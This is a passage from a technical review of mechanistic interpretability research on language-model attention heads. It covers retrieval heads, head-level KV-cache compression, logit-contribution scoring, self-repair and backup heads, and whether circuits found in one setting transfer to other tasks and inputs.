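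This experiment alone is close to circular, because it shows only that heads chosen for copying needles are needed to copy them. Tests on other tasks are more informative. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 questions about recent news articles, so that it couldn't answer from memory. Masking retrieval heads lowered its score by as much as 23.1%, while masking other heads made no significant difference.

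Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of answering questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. Masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model gave only the answer, but it seriously hurt performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first. In that case, the model often overlooked important information in the question. They think written reasoning depends on retrieval heads because the model keeps referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. This explanation is plausible and fits the errors, but some of the difference may come from the length of the answers, because pruning also does more harm when a model has to write a long solution.

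### Storing less of a long text

If only a few heads retrieve exact details from far back in a text, the others may not need keys and values for every earlier token. Several methods therefore let only the heads that seem critical attend to the whole text and restrict the others to part of it. Wu and colleagues suggest that earlier compression methods lost facts because they discarded keys and values that retrieval heads needed.

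*HydraHead* replaces ordinary attention in most heads with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing list of keys and values. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba chose which heads would keep ordinary attention by using activation patching on Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 query heads. They changed the correct answer in a long text, for example by replacing one number with another of the same length. They then patched each head's output from the altered run into the original run and measured its direct effect on the logit difference. Finally, they used path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones.

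Only 29 heads, or 6.5%, reached the researchers' threshold of 1% of the possible fall in the logit difference. Another 407 stayed below 0.5%. As a check, the researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with outputs from the altered runs and let the model answer. Retrieval had been nearly perfect, but replacing about 1% of the heads made most answers wrong, while replacing the same number of random heads left retrieval nearly perfect.

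They then trained hybrid models in which 25% of the heads kept full attention, choosing those heads in different ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the text contained a single item to find.

| How they chose the heads with full attention | Texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens (%) | Texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.63 | 62.62 |
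| Random heads within each layer | 87.07 | 65.33 |
| Highest-ranked heads within each layer | 91.13 | 65.22 |
| Random heads from the whole model | 59.40 | 32.96 |
| Highest-ranked heads from the whole model | 98.70 | 81.73 |

Choosing the highest-ranked heads from the whole model clearly worked best. When every layer had to keep the same number of full-attention heads, the ranking helped only a little on shorter texts and not at all on longer ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving some layers more of these heads than others. This is slightly at odds with the paper's claim that retrieval is a property of individual heads, not layers, although the patching results support that claim.

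In a version with an extra scaling step, the stored keys and values for a 16,000-token text took up 35% of their original space. This is more than 25% probably because Qwen3's query heads share keys and values in groups. The researchers later trained a version on 15 billion tokens. It did much better than the original model on texts of 256,000 tokens, but scored an average of 3.40 percentage points lower on difficult reasoning tests.

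### Scoring what a head writes

The retrieval score works only when the answer appears word for word in the text. Suppose Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower in a story, and the question is which character has been to France. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that favours "Yuki". It would get no credit, because the token it attends to differs from the token the model generates.

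Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, propose a method called LOCOS that scores the written vector instead. Let $u$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for the correct answer token. What a head reads at position $j$ while generating the answer at position $i$ changes the answer's logit directly by

$$\phi_{ij}=a_{ij}\,(v_jW_O)\cdot u$$

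In one of their illustrations, a head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but writes a vector that hardly affects the logit of "Yuki". Another head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of only 0.08 but raises the logit by 1.3, so ranking the heads by attention weight puts the one with less effect first.

A head could also favour "Yuki" no matter what it reads. To remove this effect, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the text. If $N$ is the set of needle positions and $n$ is the number of positions the head can read, the score for one answer token is

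$$S=\sum_{j\in N}\phi_{ij}-\frac{|N|}{n-|N|}\sum_{j\notin N}\phi_{ij}$$

For example, suppose the needle has 10 tokens and the rest of the text has 1,000. A head that adds 0.02 to the logit from every position adds 0.2 from the needle and 20 from the rest. Scaled down to the length of the needle, the 20 becomes 0.2, so the head's score is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A head that adds 1.3 from the needle and 5 from the rest has a score of 1.3 − 0.05 = 1.25. The final score is an average over the answer tokens that the model got right.

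To test the method, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a benchmark whose answers require an inference from the needle. The texts had 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They did not zero the selected heads' outputs. Instead, they replaced each head's query with its average query, so the head could still write but no longer chose where to read according to the question. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 when intact, ablation had these effects on 800 new examples:

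| Method of choosing heads | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score from literal needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Gema and colleagues also tested five other models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, with 12 to 32 billion parameters. When they ablated 50 LOCOS heads in each, four of the models scored close to zero, and the fifth, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.077.

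LOCOS also differs from the retrieval score in that it doesn't require matching tokens and it compares the needle with the rest of the text. Gema and colleagues therefore tested a version that makes the same comparison using only attention weights. Ablating 50 heads selected with this version lowered Qwen3-8B's result to 0.148, compared with 0.292 for heads selected with the retrieval score. So a good part of LOCOS's improvement over the retrieval score doesn't depend on what the heads write.

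Scoring the written vector still helped in three of the six models, most clearly in Qwen3-32B, where ablating heads chosen by attention alone left a score of 0.346. It made little difference in two models, and in Gemma-3-27B attention alone did better: ablating 20 heads left a score of 0.118 when they were chosen by attention and 0.369 when they were chosen by LOCOS. Overall, scoring the written vector seems to make the method more dependable across models.

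The ablation test also risks circularity, because LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing any such head should lower it. To address this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which hardly changed the results. They argue that these heads also contribute strongly to the answer, but from outside the needle. This control is less decisive than they suggest, because a head can also get a negative score by attending to the needle and lowering the answer's logit, and removing it should not hurt performance.

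Their tests on other tasks are more convincing. Under the same ablation, the models could still recall facts, such as which country a city is in, and solve simple addition and subtraction problems. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell on two benchmarks that weren't used to choose the heads. It dropped from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story.

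The advantage over the older score was less consistent on these benchmarks. Ablating LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in performance in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, ablating heads chosen by the older score reduced performance more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1. Ablating LOCOS heads also reduced performance on literal needle tests in five of the six models, so the method finds heads for retrieval in general, including some that the copying test misses.

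LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it can miss heads that affect it through later layers. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They advise treating the LOCOS heads as jointly important rather than individually essential.

### Heads that focus on key sentences

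Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often dozens of sentences long, before they answer. *Thought Anchors* identified heads in these models that focus attention from later sentences on a few earlier ones, and called them "receiver heads". To find them, it averaged the attention each sentence received from later sentences, then measured how uneven these averages were using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

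For example, if five of ten sentences receive a little more attention than the other five, the kurtosis is 1. If one sentence receives more attention than the other nine, which all receive equal amounts, the kurtosis is 8.1. It is 8.1 whether that sentence receives ten times as much attention as the others or only 10% more, because kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution and not its scale. A high value therefore means that a head is selective, but not necessarily that it gives any sentence a lot of attention.

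The researchers measured the influence of sentences separately, by removing a sentence, having the model continue from that point many times and checking how much the final answers changed. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty were disproportionately influential. Ablating receiver heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than ablating other heads from the same layers. This suggests that receiver heads matter for reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than that from ablating retrieval heads. The experiment removed hundreds of heads at once, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model lost access to the key sentences in particular.

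### Heads that pick out evidence

Related work looks for heads that identify relevant documents. In *Expert Heads*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions, each with ten documents, two of which contained the evidence. They moved these two documents to nine places among the other eight, because models often neglect material in the middle of a long input. They counted a head as active on a question if it gave both evidence documents more attention than any other document.

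A head qualified as an expert head if, in all nine arrangements, it was active on more than 60% of questions and was among the top 10% of active heads by attention to the evidence. Between 12 and 18 heads in each model qualified, counting attention from the question and from the answer. They were mostly in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and somewhat deeper in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

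The researchers then used votes from five of these heads to rank documents by relevance. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the table shows how many of the top two documents contained evidence when ranked by the heads' votes, by the model when asked to rank them, and by the best separate search system.

| Questions | Votes of five heads (%) | Ranking written by the model (%) | Best search system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
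| HotpotQA | 90.72 | 66.31 | 75.23 |
| MuSiQue | 83.57 | 69.63 | 70.25 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 77.30 | 76.49 | 77.12 |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the heads' attention is a much better guide to the evidence than the ranking the model writes. The heads had an advantage on HotpotQA because the researchers had chosen them using other questions from that dataset. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the heads' attention is barely better than the written ranking.

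Expert heads were also more active when the model answered correctly, but this could be because questions with obvious evidence are easier both for the heads and for the model as a whole. None of the experiments masks a head. What the paper calls ablations only change which heads take part in the vote and leave the model itself intact. The results therefore show that these heads are useful to someone searching for evidence. To find out whether the model uses them to answer, researchers would have to mask them and compare the damage with that from masking other heads in the same layers.

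## Why can removing an important head change so little?

Masking a head that a model relies on can leave the output almost unchanged. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer, and the model's output is

$$y=\min(1,\;h_1+h_2),\qquad h_1=h_2=1$$

With both heads on, the sum is 2 and the cap keeps the output at 1. Masking just one head lowers the sum to 1, so the output stays at 1. Masking both lowers the output to 0. The table adds a third head, which also writes 1 but has no connection to the output.

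| Measure | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when masked alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in output when masked after head 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction with head 1 | – | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is zero because the sum is far above the cap, so a small change in either head makes no difference. The interaction term is the fall from masking two heads together minus the falls from masking each alone. For heads 1 and 2, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Testing heads one at a time can't distinguish the two useful heads from the useless one.

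Neither head changes its output in this example. In trained models, later components often change their outputs after an ablation in ways that recover part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known case is the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads for its three name movers, the heads that normally copy the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. They zeroed groups of heads and recorded how far the logit difference between the two names fell from 2.57, its value in the intact model.

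| Heads removed | Sum of the falls when removed one at a time | Fall when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three heads that write most of the answer lowered the logit difference by only 0.28. Removing all 11 lowered it by almost twice as much as expected from the single ablations, so the two groups do compensate for each other. Even then, about half of the logit difference remained.

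Gong and colleagues also measured what each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference:

| Group | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups added 1.11 more than before and the other 133 heads added 1.17 more, so the known backups account for slightly less than half of the compensation by heads. The other 133 include the negative name movers, so some of the compensation probably came from heads working less strongly against the answer, rather than from heads taking over the copying.

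### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They computed each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer before and after replacing the output of one attention layer.

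In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the later feed-forward blocks, which lowered the preferred answer's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Both changes reduce the total effect of the ablation without reducing the ablated layer's direct effect, so the two measures disagreed in most layers.

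This model learned backups even though its training didn't use dropout or any related method. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so a network with spare parts does better. That would give a model a reason to learn backups, but it can't be the whole explanation, since this model learned them without it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the data used to train the Pythia models. They defined self-repair as

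$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the correct logit a little. The amount of repair also varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later changes in the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so that removing the head raised the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation or follow simple rules.

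One cause they identified needs no change in any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final vector by a scaling factor $S$ proportional to its length. A head that supports the model's prediction usually writes a vector that points partly in the same direction as the rest of the sum. Removing that vector makes the sum shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, and everything that remains grows:

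$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it applies to the whole logit, not only the part from the head.

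Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head that they chose as a clear example, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases when they resampled the output, 99% when they used the average output and 100% when they used zeros. Zeroing some heads even raised the correct token's logit in places where those heads had helped.

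Their other cause is a small number of feed-forward neurons that partly erase what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.8. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 1.2 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that different neurons were responsible on different prompts. Unlike a backup, which switches on after the ablation, the neuron in this example switches off.

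### Searching for dormant backups

Wang and colleagues had to study one circuit in detail to find its backups. Gong and colleagues propose a general search, which they call conditional co-ablation. It starts from a set of heads $S$ that a researcher already considers important. For every other head $u$, it measures how much ablating $u$ changes the logits, first in the intact model and then with $S$ removed:

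$$\delta_u=z_0-z_{\{u\}},\qquad \delta_{u|S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}$$

Here $z_0$ stands for the logits of the intact model and $z_M$ for the logits without the heads in $M$. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}_u=\mathcal E(\delta_{u|S})-\mathcal E(\delta_u)$$

The size $\mathcal E$ is the average over prompts of the variance in logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the predictions, and $\mathcal E$ is correctly zero in that case.

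In the two-head example, removing head 1 raises head 2's effect from 0 to 1 and leaves head 3's effect at 0. Gong and colleagues use a nearly identical toy model to prove that some backups cannot be found from each head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, because all three can be the same for a perfectly dormant backup and a useless head. Gong and colleagues also show that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. With three name movers removed, the sum has seven terms for each head: one for each name mover, one for each pair and one for all three.

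They tested the search on the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small, leaving out the three name movers. The results below are ROC-AUC scores, each the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | Model state measured | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
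| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters because neither state alone ranks the heads well by ablation effect. But the third row shows that the intact model does contain evidence of the backups. Their output vectors tend to be long on the same prompts as the name movers' vectors. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only measurements of each head by itself, and real backups are not perfectly dormant.

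The top of the list can also be unreliable even when the ROC-AUC is high. The eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included six.

Several controls support the result. The search still scored 0.909 when restricted to the last three layers, which contain all the known backups, so it does not succeed simply by favouring late layers. Gong and colleagues also selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Starting from these sets, the search scored about 0.40, worse than guessing, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much the ablation disrupts the model. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values raised the score to 0.983 and preserved about 80% of the backups' growth, so rescaling explains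 little of the result.

The list of known backups could favour conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues had found those heads by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little directly. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. However, single ablation was bound to do badly because the list included only heads that contribute little directly.

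The researchers tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair by removing the name movers while holding eight other heads at their normal outputs, so that those eight could not respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.90 when the eight were the heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest, 0.57 when they were known backups and 0.27 when they were random heads. But it fell by 1.36 when they were the top eight heads of a gradient method, none of which is a known backup. A large loss in this test therefore doesn't show that the heads are backups.

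The evidence from other settings is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests with different removed heads and prompt forms, the score correlated positively with a direct measure of repair, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight larger or differently designed models, removing the heads selected by the score along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. But a gradient method that used only the intact model was, on average, slightly better at finding heads whose removal did damage.

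### A response that is present before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, and that no component switches on to compensate for an ablation. In their account, later components always respond to an important signal, and many partly oppose it. Ablation removes the signal, so the opposition disappears too, and observers mistake its disappearance for compensation.

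To test this, they vary the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in which answer is right. If a component has the value $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on the other, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta=a'-a$ the difference. Setting the component to any value $v$ then gives it a dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

The dose is +1 at the component's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the value from the other prompt. The head in the earlier comparison of replacement values outputs 4.8 when the answer is "A" and 5.2 when it is "B". Replacing its output with the average, 5.0, gives a dose of 0 on both kinds of input. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of +25 on "A" inputs and −25 on "B" inputs. Zeroing the head therefore sent an "A" signal 25 times as strong as normal on both kinds of input, which explains why the model in that example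 answered "A" every time with near certainty.

In real components, $m$ and $\Delta$ vary between pairs of prompts, so the same ablation gives each pair a different dose. This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test ordinary text.

They used a task where the model judges whether a statement is true or false, in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. They set the core to different doses and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. This is the amount by which the preference for the right verdict falls when $r$ takes its value from the other prompt, with the core held at the corresponding dose there. Between doses of −1 and +1,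 the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes independently of the core, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a counterweight if the slope is negative and a relay if it is positive.

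For example, one neuron in the Gemma model has a constant of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. On this line, its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 with the core at the midpoint, and +0.40 with the core at its value for the false statement. The same line describes the neuron throughout, although the rise in its contribution makes it seem to compensate as the core fails.

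Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines also predicted contributions at two doses not used to fit them, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers examined, much less than the possible 30% on ordinary text.

The law is only approximate. Both extra doses lay between doses used for fitting, and there a curve or a simple interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the contributions better than the line did. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The components in these four models were single neurons or individual directions within a head's output, and Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The 52 to 16 split is therefore weak evidence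 about components in general.

They tested whole heads only in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They varied two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in the two layers above.

| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope (standard error) | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 (0.021) | Yes |
| Layer 11, head 2 | Backup | −0.127 (0.010) | Yes |
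| Layer 10, head 2 | Backup | −0.084 (0.006) | Yes |
| Layer 11, head 6 | Backup | −0.058 (0.005) | Yes |
| Layer 10, head 0 | Name mover | −0.055 (0.012) | Yes |
| Layer 11, head 10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 (0.025) | No |
| Layer 11, head 9 | Backup | −0.018 (0.002) | Yes |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup | −0.018 (0.007) | Yes |
| Layer 10, head 6 | Backup | −0.012 (0.007) | No |
| Layer 10, head 1 | Backup | −0.004 (0.006) | No |

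Seven heads followed the law, all as counterweights, and two others barely responded. The response of head 10 in layer 11 was curved, but it became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 7 in layer 10 along with the name movers. They infer that head 10 receives the signal mostly through head 7.

Which heads pass depends partly on the analysis. All ten passed with different reference values. When the researchers left out the measurements at the normal dose, two heads no longer passed, and a head in an earlier layer that the name movers can't influence began to pass.

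### Where the two accounts conflict

A counterweight doesn't have to oppose the answer in the intact model. One with a constant of 0.2 and a slope of −0.2 contributes 0 at the normal dose and 0.2 at the midpoint, so a test that removes the signal couldn't distinguish it from a dormant backup. The backups in GPT-2 small together add 0.57 to the right answer even in the intact model, so "opposition" describes how they respond to the name movers, not their overall contribution.

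The two papers partly disagree about what counts as compensation. Suppose a head contributes −0.9 in the intact model and 0 after another head is ablated. This change helps the answer, but conditional co-ablation would rank the head low because its effect has become smaller. The strongest counterweight, head 7 in layer 10, is a negative name mover, and Gong and colleagues criticize a rival method for often selecting it. They require a backup to become more important, whereas Ahmad and colleagues consider reduced opposition the main form of self-repair.

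The two studies also reach different results for head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when all three name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response, but they varied only two of the name movers, swapped their signal instead of zeroing their output, and measured total rather than direct effects. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

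The real conflict is over whether a backup is inactive until something fails. Gong and colleagues ran a graded experiment that bears on this, scaling down the name movers in steps and measuring the average cost of then removing one backup:

| Remaining strength of the name movers (%) | Logit difference | Further fall from removing one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 75 | 2.502 | 0.062 |
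| 50 | 2.441 | 0.076 |
| 25 | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 0 | 2.357 | 0.104 |

The backups gained importance in almost equal steps, starting with the first. A single switch that turns on at some level of damage would have produced a jump, so these results fit a continuous response better. But they are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and many switches that turn on at different levels could also average out to a straight line.

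Even if every head's contribution followed a straight line, that wouldn't answer the question. In the two-head example, head 2 contributes nothing in the intact model, but its contribution rises in a straight line as head 1 weakens. The table compares head 2 with a counterweight whose constant is 1 and slope is −1.

| Strength of head 1 | Contribution of head 2 | Contribution of the counterweight |
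|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (normal) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The two match everywhere between full removal and normal strength, the range that Gong and colleagues tested. Ahmad and colleagues also reversed the signal, and seven heads stayed close to a straight line. This result is evidence against a simple cap like the one in the example, but a head could respond to a reversed signal and still be inactive in the intact model.

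A more decisive experiment would strengthen the name movers' signal slightly above normal, as well as weaken it in small steps, and measure every later head separately on each prompt. When the signal is stronger than normal, the contribution of a standing counterweight should fall, while that of a dormant backup should stay the same. Both papers' graded experiments only weaken the signal from its normal strength.

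So far, the evidence for a standing response is strongest for head 7 in layer 10, which already works against the right name in the intact model. The backup heads probably respond gradually, but their behaviour above normal strength is unknown.

### A task where nothing takes over

Models compensate very little for some ablations. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between living and lifeless causes. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. The researchers ranked the connections between components in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B by estimated importance for this choice. They needed about 2% of the connections in Qwen, and 7% to 13% in the other models, to restore at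 least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence.

Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of the difference in every model. Ablating other sets of 20 from the top 200 left at least 58%. The models could therefore do little to make up for the loss of the most important connections.

Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup circuit by removing connections and repeating the search on what remained. The best new circuit restored at most 0.04% of the difference in any model when they removed the whole original circuit, and at most 5.6% when they removed only the top 20 connections.

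This is good evidence against a compact backup circuit for this task, though Punzo and colleagues note that redundancy could be spread over many more connections or show up with a different measure. The circuits consisted mainly of feed-forward blocks, and the connection from the input to the first block was among the most important. Cutting a connection that early may leave any backup without the information it needs, whereas removing the name movers in GPT-2 small leaves both names available to heads in later layers.

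## Are the same heads essential for every task, input and training run?

A list of essential heads comes from one trained model, one task and one set of examples. Michel and colleagues' check on a second dataset was a mild test, because it used the same model and task. Other researchers have changed the task, the words in the prompt, the language or the stage of training.

### Different tasks

*Self-Attention Attribution* compared BERT's heads across four classification datasets. In MNLI and RTE, the model judges whether one text follows from another. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SST-2, whether a single sentence is positive or negative.

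The paper scores each attention weight by scaling all the weights in a layer from 0 up to their normal values. With $A$ for the layer's attention weights and $F$ for the probability of the right answer, the score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij}=a_{ij}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, it averages the slope over 20 steps, whereas the gradient score uses only the slope at full strength. A head's importance is its largest score on each example, averaged over 200 examples.

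The heads' scores correlated strongly among the three datasets of text pairs. The important heads for SST-2, a sentiment dataset, differed from those for RTE and MRPC. But each dataset had its own fine-tuned copy of BERT, so the models shared only their architecture and starting weights. Sentiment may need different heads, or fine-tuning may have adapted different heads to it.

Further training can adapt many different sets of heads to a task. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned heads and feed-forward blocks from BERT and found smaller networks that did about as well as the full model. Even the worst networks they could select remained highly trainable, and the best ones were unstable. Good performance after retraining is therefore poor evidence that the task needs those particular heads.

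We should also expect two tasks' lists to differ somewhat by chance, because Nam and colleagues' gates selected different heads when the random seed changed.

### Testing a ranking on another dataset

A ranking from one dataset supports a claim about that model, that dataset and that way of measuring importance. One way to check whether it holds more widely is to rank the heads again on another dataset and compute Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_h$ is the difference between a head's two ranks and there are $n$ heads, it is

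$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose ten heads rank from A to J in importance on one dataset, and C, D, A, B, then E to J on another. Four heads have moved by two places, so Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90. Yet keeping only the top two heads would mean keeping A and B for the first dataset and C and D for the second. The correlation is high mainly because the less important heads rank the same on both datasets. A low correlation can also mislead, because a mask chosen on one dataset may still work on the other if the heads it keeps do the same job as the ones ranked higher there.

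A more informative test is to choose a mask on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another. The table gives an invented example with masks of equal size. The random masks keep as many heads in each layer as the chosen ones.

| Heads left on | Accuracy on task X (%) | Accuracy on task Y (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 80 |
| Mask chosen on X | 86 | 70 |
| Mask chosen on Y | 78 | 76 |
| Random masks | 60 | 68 |

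The mask chosen on X keeps seven eighths of the full model's accuracy on Y, but this is weak evidence of transfer because random masks do almost as well. Y's own mask beats them by 8 points and X's mask by only 2, so 25% of the advantage carries over. From Y to X, 18 of 26 points carry over, or 69%.

When researchers compare masks from different datasets, they should also choose the mask several times on fresh examples from the same dataset. Otherwise, they can't tell whether two masks differ because the datasets differ or because the selection is noisy.

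### Rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) included such repeats. They kept the model, the task and the prompt format fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model should then predict the target, a task that induction heads perform.

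The researchers drew all the words in each prompt from one of four frequency bands, based on counts in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. In a fifth condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

They searched for circuits made of connections between heads and feed-forward blocks, not for sets of heads. Their algorithm, ACDC, tests each connection by replacing the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output probabilities barely change, it removes the connection. They ran the search three times per condition, with new words each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

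The overlap in the table is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The accuracies are for prompts from the band used to find the circuit and for prompts from other bands.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, same band (%) | Accuracy, other bands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 |
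| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands share little more than a third of their connections. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlap only slightly more, and each circuit works almost as well on other bands as on its own. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". They argue that the model has several routes that do the same work, and that small differences between inputs affect which ones the algorithm keeps.

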